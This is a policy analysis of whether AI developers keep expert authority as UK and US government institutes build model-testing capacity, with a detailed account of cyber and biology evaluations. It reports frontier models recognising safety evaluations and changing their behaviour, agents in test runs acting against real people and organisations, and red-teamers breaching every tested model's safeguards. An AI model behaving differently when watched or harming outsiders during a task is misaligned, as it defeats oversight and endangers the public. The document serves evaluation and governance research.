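# AI developers' expert authority and the growth of government technical capacity

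## What expert authority is and what it would mean for it to last

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their staff know things about a new model that outsiders at first cannot, such as what data went into it, how it behaved during training and how the company already uses it. A government that wants to know whether the model could help someone make a chemical weapon has often had to ask the developer. Since 2023, several national governments have set up bodies that test models themselves. Their work may weaken the companies' expert authority, but that authority may grow if training becomes more expensive and secretive faster than governments learn to test models.

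The outcome matters because private firms make many of the most consequential decisions about frontier AI. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) lists these decisions as what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) would also have the provider or another "upstream" authority decide whether to release a capability at all, because the provider sees the evidence of catastrophic risk first. On that reasoning, knowing more about a model gives the provider a claim to make decisions about it. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says governments and developers are already competing to define the rules for access to frontier models and control over them. If officials cannot tell whether a developer's account of its model is right, the public's protection depends on the company's candour and the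 quality of its own tests.

### The UK and US institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, succeeding a government taskforce formed earlier that year, and took its present name in 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and calls itself a research organisation. It tests leading models before and after their release and tells British and allied policymakers what it finds. Several of its leaders came from the companies whose models it tests, including its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who led the governance team at OpenAI. UK AISI is not a regulator, and it cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, fine a company or stop a release. It says its access lets it "support" companies' safety decisions, but the companies make those decisions.

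Its US counterpart has had three names. The Commerce Department announced it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and housed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop, a news site on government technology, saw a turn away from the word "safety" but reported that the centre's main role looked about the same. MacKenzie noted in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that it would stay inside NIST. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though CAISI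 remains the more familiar name.

CAISI has no regulatory power either. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's public page, says the centre is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The page also describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government and charges it with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so the centre both evaluates companies' models and defends the companies' interests abroad.

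### Private authority and expert authority

The idea that a company can hold authority, and not just power, comes from the study of international relations. *Private Authority and International Affairs* (Haufler, Porter and Cutler, 1999) describes firms that cooperated across borders to set rules for themselves and others in areas where governments would not intervene and international organisations could not govern well. Haufler, Porter and Cutler asked whether these firms were supplying something the public needed or organising to keep governments out.

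In *The emergence of private authority in the international system*, Hall and Biersteker (2002) define authority as power that those subject to it accept as legitimate without coercion. Companies and other non-state actors hold private authority when others, often including states, accept their power over public matters as legitimate. This consent may come from persuasion, trust or apathy. On Hall and Biersteker's account, an official who has never looked into a question may still be consenting to the authority of whoever answered it.

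States can help create private authority. Hall and Biersteker ask whether a state that has lost functions to private actors delegated them, enabled the transfer, let it happen or was unable to prevent it. They argue that politicians who say global markets leave them no choice help create the market's authority. In the same volume, Stephen Kobrin traces part of the loss of sovereignty to research and development costs in high-technology industries, which grew so large that governments had to trade autonomy against efficiency and mostly chose efficiency.

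Expert authority is narrower. A developer has it on a given question when others defer to the developer because they believe it knows the answer better than they do. The stress on deference comes from Avant, Finnemore and Sell (2010), in *Who governs the globe?*, who count corporations among the actors that try to govern the issues they care about. They define authority as the ability to induce deference in others. Desentis (2019), who summarises their chapter in Spanish, explains that to defer is to go along with a decision out of recognition for whoever made it, even without liking it or being convinced. Besides expert authority they distinguish four types:

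- Institutional authority comes from an office in an established organisation, such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF).
- Delegated authority is on loan from a higher authority.
- Principled authority comes from standing for values or moral causes that others respect.
- Capacity-based authority comes from a reputation for getting things done.

Frontier developers plausibly also hold some capacity-based authority, since they build systems that no ministry has built. UK AISI, by contrast, had delegated authority from the day ministers founded it but has had to earn expert authority. According to Desentis, Avant and colleagues say that institutions usually do this by hiring experts to widen the authority they already have, as the IMF does with economists from prestigious universities.

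Pinto (2013), a public management consultant, objected in a review of the book that expertise, principle and capacity are sources of influence, and that only states have authority in the full sense because they can back it with coercion. The objection has some force on the question of who may rightfully rule. It matters less to the question of whether officials defer to companies, because researchers can observe deference whether they call its source authority or influence.

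Calmettes and Pfister (2025), in *Constructing business authority in global governance*, argue that authority depends on winning recognition, and doesn't follow automatically from money, technology or specialised knowledge, as earlier writers often assumed. They say firms find this particularly hard because everybody knows they seek profit, and they must persuade others that they also serve the public. Sending's *The Politics of Expertise* likewise treats authority as something won in a continuous competition for recognition. If they are right, nobody can judge a developer's authority by its research output or its stock of chips.

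### Why governments defer

The classic account of deference to experts is Haas's *Introduction* (1992), which opened a journal issue on what he called epistemic communities. These are networks of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Members of such a community share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for what counts as valid knowledge, and a policy project that they think will improve human welfare.

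Haas's explanation starts from uncertainty. Leaders facing a thinning ozone layer or a nuclear arms race may not know which outcomes are likely, and so may not know what their own interests are. Leaders need somebody to interpret the physical or social process and explain what would follow from acting on it, because raw data and guesses about other states' intentions are not enough. They often don't notice the limits of their understanding until a crisis or shock disrupts their routines. They then turn to specialists, who may later take posts in the bureaucracy.

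Haas sets out two views of how decision-makers treat expert advice after a shock, and the difference matters for interpreting the record on AI. Organisation theorists expect them to look for information and defer to whoever can give credible technical advice. Political scientists expect leaders to defer only to advice that helps them do what they already wanted. Haas thought that even on the political view, leaders might defer when they couldn't tell which course served them. He also thought that experts might keep the authority leaders gave them in a crisis after it had passed.

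AI companies fit Haas's definition badly because they compete with one another and pursue profit alongside any common project for human welfare. A better candidate is the wider circle of researchers who move between companies, universities and institutes such as UK AISI and who broadly agree on what makes a test sound. If government testers and developers belong to the same circle, the testers could more easily contradict the developers credibly, since both sides would accept the method, but they could also share blind spots. The theory offers limited guidance here because most research on epistemic communities consists of single case studies of groups of scientists, a limitation Cross (2013) criticized in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*.

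### Knowing more, receiving deference, controlling the evidence

Arguments about developers and governments often fail to distinguish between a knowledge advantage, deference and control of the evidence. A knowledge advantage is whatever a developer knows about its models that a government does not. Officials show deference when they take the developer's word. Control of the evidence is the power to decide who may examine a model, its weights (the trained numbers that determine its behaviour), its training records and its test results, and what the public may learn about them.

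These do not always go together, even in ordinary cases. A company can control a large store of logs that none of its staff has read. A government weapons laboratory may understand nerve agents far better than any AI company, and so be the better judge of whether a model's answers about them are dangerous, but the company still decides whether the laboratory gets access to the model. CAISI's remit reflects this division, since NIST has it develop evaluation methods with the Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies.

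Developers' knowledge advantage has two parts. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) separates proprietary secrecy, which disclosure can in principle remove, from a widening gap between what AI systems can do and what overseers can understand, which disclosure alone does not close. The paper borrows a distinction from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans between interactional expertise, which is enough to hold a competent conversation with specialists, and contributory expertise, which is enough to do the work oneself. It argues that AI regulators mostly have interactional expertise, which starts to become inadequate as systems grow more capable. Developers must lack some of this understanding too, since a company can train a model without understanding it well. They may know more than outsiders and still not understand a good deal about their own systems.

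The best measurement of whether a knowledge advantage produces deference comes from a neighbouring field. In *The heart of bureaucratic power*, Liese, Herold and colleagues (2021) surveyed policy officials in the national ministries of 121 countries. They asked how far the officials recognised the expert authority of nine international bureaucracies, including the IMF and the World Bank, in eight areas of farm and financial policy. They found only some indications that ministries with less knowledge deferred more. The strongest predictor of deference was the belief that a body was dealing effectively with global problems. Perceived objectivity was the weakest of the factors associated with authority, and perceived impartiality had no association with it.

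These results cannot be applied directly to AI companies, because the bodies in the survey have no shareholders. The survey also had a response rate of 38 per cent and relied on officials' ratings of their own deference on a seven-point scale, which are weaker evidence than a record of decisions. Still, the finding is evidence against the assumption that whoever knows most gets believed.

Liese and colleagues also define deference strictly, excluding both coercion and persuasion by argument, although Hall and Biersteker had counted persuasion among the sources of authority. Under the strict definition, an AI developer that convinces officials by giving them its full test data has gained influence without using authority. The more officials can check for themselves, the less their agreement shows about whom they trust.

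### Four cases

A large or small knowledge advantage can go with high or low deference, and all four combinations occur.

| | High deference | Low deference |
|---|---|---|
| Large advantage | US president and frontier developers, 2026 | US policymakers and scientists, postwar decades |
| Small advantage | Member states and the IMF on development | CAISI and the Chinese developer Z.ai on what its model can do |

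At a meeting with technology executives in September 2026, a questioner asked President Trump whether those present thought AI needed no guardrails or regulation. He answered that there was a belief in "tremendous self-regulation" and named the Justice Department and the FBI as bodies that could deal with wrongdoing, according to the IANS wire report *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The companies know far more about their unreleased models than the White House does, and the president was content to leave safeguards largely to them. It is less clear whether he was recognising their expertise. He also spoke of keeping the American lead over China, and a leader who wants speed has reason to welcome advice that regulation is unnecessary. If that was his reason, his deference was of the kind Haas's political scientists expected, and it might end when his aims changed.

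Scientists in postwar American government knew much more about technical matters than politicians did, but often had little influence on policy. According to Haas, the number of scientific and technical staff on the federal payroll rose from 123,927 in 1954 to 238,041 in 1983. He thought that this sort of growth had increased deference to technical expertise in general. Yet the studies he reviewed found that scientists had at best slight and temporary effects on policy and regulation. When the evidence was ambiguous and experts split into camps, politics tended to settle the issue. An increase in a government's technical staff is therefore not enough to show that its decisions have changed.

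Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that it published the trained parameters for anyone with enough computing power to run. CAISI did its own assessment, which NIST lists on the centre's page. Z.ai has a fairly small advantage over a competent tester in judging what GLM-5.2 can do, and American officials had no need to take its word. Z.ai's advantage may be large, however, in judging whether somebody planted a backdoor during training, because it did not release the training records with the weights. CAISI's remit includes looking for backdoors in what it calls adversaries' systems, so deference is low on that question too. The same company and model therefore belong in different rows of the table depending on the question.

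In the remaining combination, an actor receives more deference than its knowledge warrants. Avant and colleagues point out that actors seen as competent are given new tasks, including some they are neither equipped nor competent to do. Their example, as Desentis reports it, is the IMF. Member states came to regard it as more capable than the World Bank and gave it work that had been the Bank's. Pinto judged that the IMF was plainly not equipped to play a development role on top of its financial one. The same could happen to a successful AI company if officials, impressed by its models, began to ask it about labour markets or military strategy.

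The IMF is also an example of authority growing while the expert's advantage shrinks, because its reputation led it into fields where it knew less. Government testing could have a similar effect on AI developers. Suppose UK AISI examines a model, learns a great deal about it and reports nothing alarming. The knowledge gap between the government and the developer has narrowed, but the developer can now tell legislators that a state institute has examined the model, and they may trust the company more than before.

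A developer's authority could also fall while its lead in knowledge grows. For example, a developer might train a more capable model in greater secrecy, which widens its lead. If the model then causes serious harm that the company had called unlikely, legislators may stop accepting the company's assurances, even though they understand this model less well than the one before it. The survey of ministries makes this plausible, because perceived effectiveness predicted deference better than the knowledge gap did, and a public failure damages perceived effectiveness. *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* (2026) finds a similar pattern across many fields, in which private actors take on a larger role and states often reassert their authority afterwards.

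### When authority counts as durable

A developer's expert authority on a question is durable if officials keep basing decisions on the developer's findings after they become able to reach their own. Officials who rely on a company because they cannot check its claims are dependent on it, and that dependence may last for decades without showing what they would do if they had a choice. Evidence about durability therefore has to come from questions on which governments have acquired some evaluation capacity, meaning the staff, tools, computing power and subject knowledge needed to test a model and interpret the result.

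The first question is whether a government can use its own evidence to contradict a developer. If a company says that its model gives no real help to a novice working on a pathogen, and a government institute disagrees, could the institute defend its view without relying on data the company selected? The answer will vary with the subject and with the depth of access, meaning how much of the model and its development the company lets outsiders examine.

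Published disagreements are the clearest sign that a government institute can contradict a company, but their absence proves little. The institute may have tested a company's claim and found it true, or it may have found a problem and raised it in private. UK AISI and CAISI both have a motive to keep problems private because they depend on the companies' goodwill for early access to unreleased models. A fair count of disagreements would therefore include less visible signs, such as a postponed release, a safeguard that a company added after a government test, or a public claim that it withdrew.

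The hardest sign to observe, and the closest to authority itself, is whose finding a decision rests on. When the developer and the institute agree, a minister's decision to follow them does not show whose finding mattered. When they disagree, or the minister acted before the institute reported, one can ask whether the decision would have been different had the institute found the opposite. Formal mandates do not show this. Liese and colleagues distinguish authority on paper, which a government confers by delegation, from authority in practice, which shows in behaviour, and warn that the first is weak evidence of the second.

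Judging who holds expert authority also requires a decision to examine. If no law lets a government stop a release, its failure to stop one reflects its lack of legal power and is no evidence of whom it believes. For institutes without regulatory power, the relevant decisions are what the government buys, which exports it permits, what it tells the operators of power grids and hospitals, and what legislators write into law. The company's own decision to release a model is also relevant. If a developer holds back a model because UK AISI found a flaw, and takes the institute's word for it, the developer is deferring to the state, and expert authority on that question has moved from the company to the state without any change in the law.

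Expert authority may well vary from one question to the next. Officials in the ministry survey gave the IMF, the World Bank and the OECD (a policy organisation of mostly rich countries) less authority on monetary policy than on the other financial topics. In AI, a government could come to trust its own testers on chemical weapons and still take a developer's word on what happened during training. Some questions, such as how much risk the public should bear for faster medical research, are not for experts to decide, because they concern who gains and who loses. Haas observed that policy choices remain political in this respect however much science informs them. A company that decides such a question exercises private authority, however much it knows about the subject.

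The length of the record also matters. Delimatsis points out in *The Resilience of Private Authority in Times of Crisis* that reliance on private expertise has not prevented regulatory disasters, and Haas expected deference to shift after shocks. If officials accepted developers' assurances for three years without a shock, that would be weak evidence that the developers' authority will last, because the event most likely to make officials withdraw their trust would not have happened yet.

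## The case that developers' advantage will shrink and the case that it will widen

Forecasts about developers' authority rest mostly on argument because the record since 2023 is short. Some people argue that governments will soon be able to check developers' claims themselves, while others argue that governments will fall further behind every year. Both arguments are about developers' knowledge advantage and are only indirectly relevant to deference.

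### Why the advantage might shrink

1. States can hire enough experts to test frontier models.
2. Developers will give those experts access to their models, or governments will make them.
3. Checking a claim about a model takes far less money, staff and computing power than building the model.
4. On weapons and intelligence, the state already knows more about the hazard than any company.
5. Therefore governments will soon be able to judge for themselves whether a developer's claims are true.

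Rishi Sunak, who set up UK AISI as prime minister, made the political case for government evaluation of AI in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He said companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" and that democratic institutions should do it instead. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs UK AISI, told the paper that government has a role to play in getting the technology right. Ilott and Leung, two of the institute's leaders, made the technical case in *Our First Year*. They wrote that they were creating a "technical authority on AI safety" whose tests would give governments an empirical basis for deciding whether to intervene. By then, UK AISI had evaluated 16 models.

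The premises about staff and access have some support. UK AISI employs about 100 people, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have worked with it on tests. CAISI, however, has no permanent leader and no recent publications, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Developers still decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out.

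The case that developers' advantage will shrink depends mostly on the premise that checking a model takes far fewer resources than building one. Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates in *The Closing Window* that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs) to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. Barnett concludes that a dangerous model would be very hard to contain once it existed, but the small number of GPUs needed also helps testers, because most tests only require running the model. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives everyday examples of work that is easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, and a website like Instagram takes a team years to write, although anyone can quickly see whether it works.

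The comparison makes the tester's job look a little too easy. A sudoku has 81 squares and a checker can look at all of them, but nobody can try every request that a user might make of a model. A claim that a model's safeguards hold is therefore very hard to confirm but easy to refute, since one successful attack is enough. UK AISI's red team, a group that plays the part of attackers, needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. So the premise is more useful to a government that wants to show that a developer is wrong than to one that wants to certify a model as safe. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the science as too new for such certification.

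Developers accept the premise about weapons, at least in part. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* explains that information about nuclear weapons is so sensitive that it is hard for "a private company acting alone" to evaluate the risks. Anthropic therefore went to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the nuclear stockpile.

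### Why the advantage might widen

1. The cost of training frontier models grows faster than public budgets.
2. Competition and fear of theft lead developers to disclose less about how they train.
3. Developers keep their strongest models inside the company.
4. AI speeds up the developers' own research, so the companies with the best models also improve fastest.
5. Therefore outsiders fall further behind each year.

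Olivia Shen, who directs the strategic technologies programme at the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, told The New York Times that governments are "losing pace every day". Jade Leung, co-author of *Our First Year*, said in 2026 that what keeps her up at night is the speed of the technology relative to the institutions that have to respond to it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that government agencies in general are losing pace, and that the companies they regulate already use tools the agencies cannot match.

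Computing power for frontier training has grown by four to five times a year for over a decade, according to *24 months*, a newsletter article from UK Sovereign AI. No public budget grows that fast for long. IFP, a US think tank that wants a much larger CAISI, says competition already keeps much knowledge about frontier capabilities out of public view. Developers worried about foreign spies have a further reason to limit who sees their weights and methods. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators cannot independently find out which models developers keep inside the company, let alone what those models can do.

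Automated AI research would turn these separate difficulties into a self-reinforcing process. Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could produce rapid progress in algorithms just by being run. If a developer kept such a model to itself and used it to build the next one, its staff would learn methods that no outsider had seen, and learn them faster with each generation. Even a government that doubled its team every year could understand a shrinking share of what the company knows.

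### Threshold or parity

The two arguments are more compatible than they seem. The case that developers' advantage will shrink requires only that a government gain enough evaluation capacity to tell whether a particular claim is true. The case that it will widen shows that the total gap will grow, but this means governments cannot judge for themselves only if checking a developer's claims takes technical capacity close to the developer's own. The dispute depends on that assumption. If it is false, governments could become able to check more and more claims even as the gap widened every year.

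A toy model with invented numbers illustrates the point. A company spends 1,000 units of money in year 0 and triples its spending each year. A government spends 10 units on testing in year 0 and raises that by half each year. A sound test of whether the company's model could help a novice make a nerve agent costs 50 units a year, including staff, tools and computing. In the last two columns, that cost rises as models become more capable, by 20 per cent a year in one and by 100 per cent a year in the other.

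| Year | Company spending | Government spending | Ratio | Cost of test, fixed | Cost of test, rising 20% a year | Cost of test, doubling each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 9,000 | 22.5 | 400 | 50 | 72 | 200 |
| 4 | 81,000 | 50.6 | 1,600 | 50 | 104 | 800 |
| 6 | 729,000 | 114 | 6,400 | 50 | 149 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 6,561,000 | 256 | 25,600 | 50 | 215 | 12,800 |

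The ratio of company to government spending doubles every year, reaching 1,600 to 1 by year 4. If the cost of the test stays fixed, that is also the first year the government can afford it. If the cost rises by 20 per cent a year, the government can't afford the test until year 8. If the cost doubles each year, the government can never afford it, and its budget falls from a fifth of the cost at the start to about 6 per cent by year 4. Even a government that began with 60 units, enough to pay for the test at the start, would fall short in year 1, with 90 units against a cost of 100.

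To put it generally, let the cost of the test grow by a factor *g* each year. The government catches up when 10 × 1.5^t is at least 50 × g^t, which is the same as (1.5/g)^t reaching 5. That happens eventually if *g* is below 1.5, and never if *g* is 1.5 or more. The company's growth rate does not appear in the condition at all. It matters only so far as it drives up the cost of checking, and the parity assumption is the extreme case in which the cost of checking triples along with the company's spending. (The model also cannot run for long. If a unit is £1 million, the company spends £6.6 trillion in year 8, so its growth would have to slow well before then.)

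IFP treats the funding CAISI needs as nearly fixed. It estimates that CAISI could do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns it in this area for $84 million a year, compared with about $15 million now, and says that evaluations can run for many years before they need major updates. If both figures held and CAISI's budget grew by half each year, it would exceed $84 million in the fifth year.

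The cost of testing probably does rise, though. IFP itself says that testers have to experiment to find the setup that brings out a model's best performance, then read through hundreds of pages of its reasoning. Some models also do better when they run for longer (known as inference scaling), so testers have to pay for long runs to see their best performance. Barnett acknowledges that the sharp difference between training and running costs comes from the way AI is built now and may become less sharp. Other factors push the cost down. UK Sovereign AI reports that the price of using AI has fallen about tenfold a year, and UK AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, so other governments don't have to write their own. On this evidence, it seems implausible that testing costs will grow nearly as fast as training costs. It is much harder to say whether they will grow more slowly than the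 institutes' budgets.

Governments can also run short of time and information. UK AISI says that its most thorough tests can take several weeks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a US executive order under which the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days with certain models before anyone else outside the company gets them. A larger budget can pay for more testers during that period but cannot extend it. Nor can any budget let an institute test a model that it does not know exists. Secrecy and unreleased models therefore threaten the case that developers' advantage will shrink, even if governments do not need parity with developers. Rising training costs threaten it only if they also make checking more expensive.

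### A different outcome for each question

A third position is that developers will lose authority on hazards but keep it on how they trained their models. In the other two arguments, developers and governments compete over a single body of knowledge. Marina Favaro, who led Anthropic's national security policy, described a division of expertise in Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). She said American industry leads in developing frontier models, while the federal government has "unique expertise" for evaluating certain national security risks.

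*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, lists nine criteria for deciding who should develop a test, including the sensitivity of the information, the depth of access the method requires and the test designer's incentives. By these criteria, government institutes are best suited to tests that need classified information and independence from the companies. Companies are well suited to tests that need deep technical expertise and extensive access to the model, provided that somebody keeps their conflict of interest in check. Tests for deception are a likely example, because some examine the inner workings of a specific model.

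The state may have less exclusive expertise than the argument for a shrinking advantage suggests. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overestimating how much of this work needs a security clearance. Many biology tests only measure how well a model helps with laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and private experts can write those. Nuclear weapons are a clearer case of knowledge that only the state holds, but even there the company gets some of the benefit. Anthropic and the NNSA jointly built a classifier, an AI system that separates harmless conversations about nuclear topics from worrying ones, and Anthropic now runs it on its users' traffic.

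Many questions require both kinds of knowledge. A government laboratory may be better at judging a model's answers about nerve agents, but testers must first draw out the best answer the model can give, and the developer has the advantage in doing that. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), some developers say that knowing their own models lets them evaluate those models more successfully, for example by writing better prompts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers found subtler weaknesses when the company gave them deeper access. On such questions, a government's ability to reach its own judgement is limited by how much of its knowledge the developer shares.

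Cyberattacks may be the area where authority is shifting most from developers to government. Under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the classified standard for dangerous cyber capability and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the agencies can catch their errors, and proposes that federally funded research centres assess the tests. If the objection is right, developers and the public would have to trust the NSA's judgments without being able to check them, much as officials have had to trust developers'.

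### A gap that disclosure cannot close

Two 2026 papers by Tony Rost, who runs the Superintelligence Governance Institute in Portland, Oregon, would undercut the argument that developers' advantage will shrink, even if all its premises about staff and access came true. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers what would happen if a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, held limited public authority. He thinks theories of government take for granted that citizens and officials can understand the reasons, or at least judge the record, of whoever holds power over them. This requires roughly similar mental powers on both sides, which Rost calls cognitive comparability. He argues that better institutions could repair some of the failures that would result from giving such a system authority, for example by limiting its remit, but could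 not restore citizens' ability to understand its reasons or contest its decisions.

The companion paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies the idea to existing arrangements. According to the paper, disclosure stops working once a system reacts to being examined. It cites evidence that frontier models can recognise a safety evaluation with about 80 per cent accuracy and adjust their behaviour. An evaluator with the full weights and training logs might therefore still be unable to predict what the model will do in ordinary use. Unlike in cases of ordinary secrecy, the developer could not solve this by sharing what it knows, because it would not have the answer either.

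The best reply to Rost's argument is that the gap it describes lies between a model and its human overseers, and the developer's staff are human too. The companion paper partly concedes this when it says that the question of whether experts should govern gives way to "whether anyone can". If nobody can tell what a model will do, the developer's assurance that it is safe deserves less deference than before, and the developer's lead over the government on that question may be small. Rost's argument is therefore a serious reason for pessimism about oversight, but a much weaker reason to think developers will keep their standing as experts.

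Regulators can also exercise some oversight without understanding a system, for example by ordering a company to shut it down. The companion paper acknowledges this, and rates the power of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to correct AI medical devices as strong because the agency can recall them. The evidence that more capable systems put more strain on oversight is thin. It consists of six cases that Rost rated alone, and he says he cannot separate the effect of more capable systems from that of weaker institutions. He rates the FDA, which has long experience and legal powers, as under strain on one of six dimensions, and courts that use much simpler sentencing software as under strain on three.

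The reply still depends on a way to check models that are more capable than their checkers, and the most likely one is help from other AI systems. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a language model that writes an entire code base. People are poor at finding all the bugs in so much code, but if a second model points to a suspected bug, a person can judge fairly easily whether it is real. A government tester could work in the same way, but developers own the strongest helper models and may not release them. If a helper has to be about as capable as the model it examines, governments would need to match developers' tools, even if not their budgets. Rost cites research in which weaker supervisors partly oversaw stronger models, so a less capable helper may be enough, but nobody yet knows how much weaker it can be and still be useful.

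## What government testing of a model can and cannot establish

Forecasts about developers' advantage depend heavily on how much work it takes to check a claim about a model. UK AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview is one example of such a check. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, but didn't release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Six days later, UK AISI published findings on the model's hacking abilities, which security experts cited widely, according to The New York Times.

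### Choosing a threat and building the tasks

Testers first decide which harm worries them and who might cause it. The Mythos tests fit an attacker who has got into a company's network and wants the model to carry out the rest of the attack. State institutes have an advantage in making this decision because they can build national security information into their tests, as UK AISI noted in 2024. An intelligence agency may know which groups want to attack a power company and what is holding them back, while an AI developer usually has to guess.

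Testers can't stage the real harm, so they build tasks that stand in for it. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each challenge tests one skill, but a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. So UK AISI also built cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. UK AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it.

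Building a cyber range takes people who know how networks are attacked and engineers who can run the range safely. UK AISI spent two years on the software it uses to evaluate models. In June 2026 it published more of that software, in addition to Inspect, with a guide for other organisations.

Biology is harder to imitate on a computer. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes several substitutes, some much closer to the real hazard than others. The simplest are two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry, which people with PhDs also answered for comparison. Other tasks ask a model to write complete laboratory instructions, and UK AISI had some of these tried out in a real laboratory. It also studied people without scientific training as they wrote instructions for a virology procedure. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds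 of producing something feasible as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A question set is easy to reuse on the next model, but a study like this needs new volunteers each time.

### Drawing out the model's best performance

A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability, or that the testers gave it poor tools or stopped it too early. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance. Much of this work goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and divide a task into steps. In one experiment in the Trends Report, UK AISI's staff spent two weeks improving a scaffold for cyber tasks, and the same model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the new scaffold, the model also reached a success rate of 25 per cent using about 13 per cent as many tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes.

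Elicitation also takes computing power. UK AISI let Mythos use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt at the range. The model was still improving as it approached that limit, and UK AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. The score therefore depends partly on how much computing power the testers were willing or able to use.

Developers' filters also hide what a model can do, because they block dangerous requests. In a later exercise, UK AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks used to practise attacks. It switched off the developers' filters for cyber requests and gave the models access to the open internet, as a capable attacker would have. It could switch off the filters only because the developers trusted it as a testing partner.

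In a small number of UK AISI's test runs, AI agents used their internet access to act against real people and organisations. After discovering this, UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute resumed most of its evaluation work around the end of September, after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and reconsidering the design of its tests. During the pause, British officials had less new evidence of their own on the most dangerous cyber abilities. A government that tests models therefore also needs to be able to contain them, which gets harder as the models become more capable.

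### Testing the safeguards

Capability tests measure what a model could do with its filters off, and safeguard tests measure how hard it is for a user to get dangerous help with the filters on. UK AISI tested the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart and got both to answer requests about biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes to do this with the first system and more than seven hours with the second. The developers' defences had improved a great deal but still failed against a skilled attacker.

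UK AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. It also found that differences in general ability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in models' resistance to attack, while the effort a company had put into its defences seemed to matter much more. For officials, a developer's reputation for building capable models is therefore poor evidence that its safeguards work.

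Safeguard testing needs specialists in attacking AI systems and a second group of experts to judge the answers. UK AISI warns that when a model answers a forbidden question, the answer may still be wrong, or a novice may be unable to use it. Judging this for the most sensitive weapons questions may require access to classified work.

### Grading and interpreting the result

Grading is fairly simple in a cyber range, because the testers can see which steps the model has completed. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison also included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and several older models from both companies, though UK AISI gave two of the oldest, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, only a tenth as many tokens. On expert-level capture-the-flag challenges,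 which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but they measure its reliability poorly. If each attempt is independent, 3 successes in 10 are consistent with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The average number of steps completed is a better basis for comparing models because it also counts partial progress.

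UK AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks on its own, once given access. Because the range had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company, UK AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network. To estimate the danger, officials would also need to know how many hospitals or water companies have weak defences and who is trying to attack them, which they are more likely to know than Anthropic is.

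The evaluation independently supported part of Anthropic's reason for withholding the model. If Mythos had failed early in the range, officials would have had reason to ask whether Anthropic was exaggerating the danger. The British government therefore had evidence on this question without relying on Anthropic to select it, though it still needed Anthropic's permission to collect it.

### Reporting to developers, officials and the public

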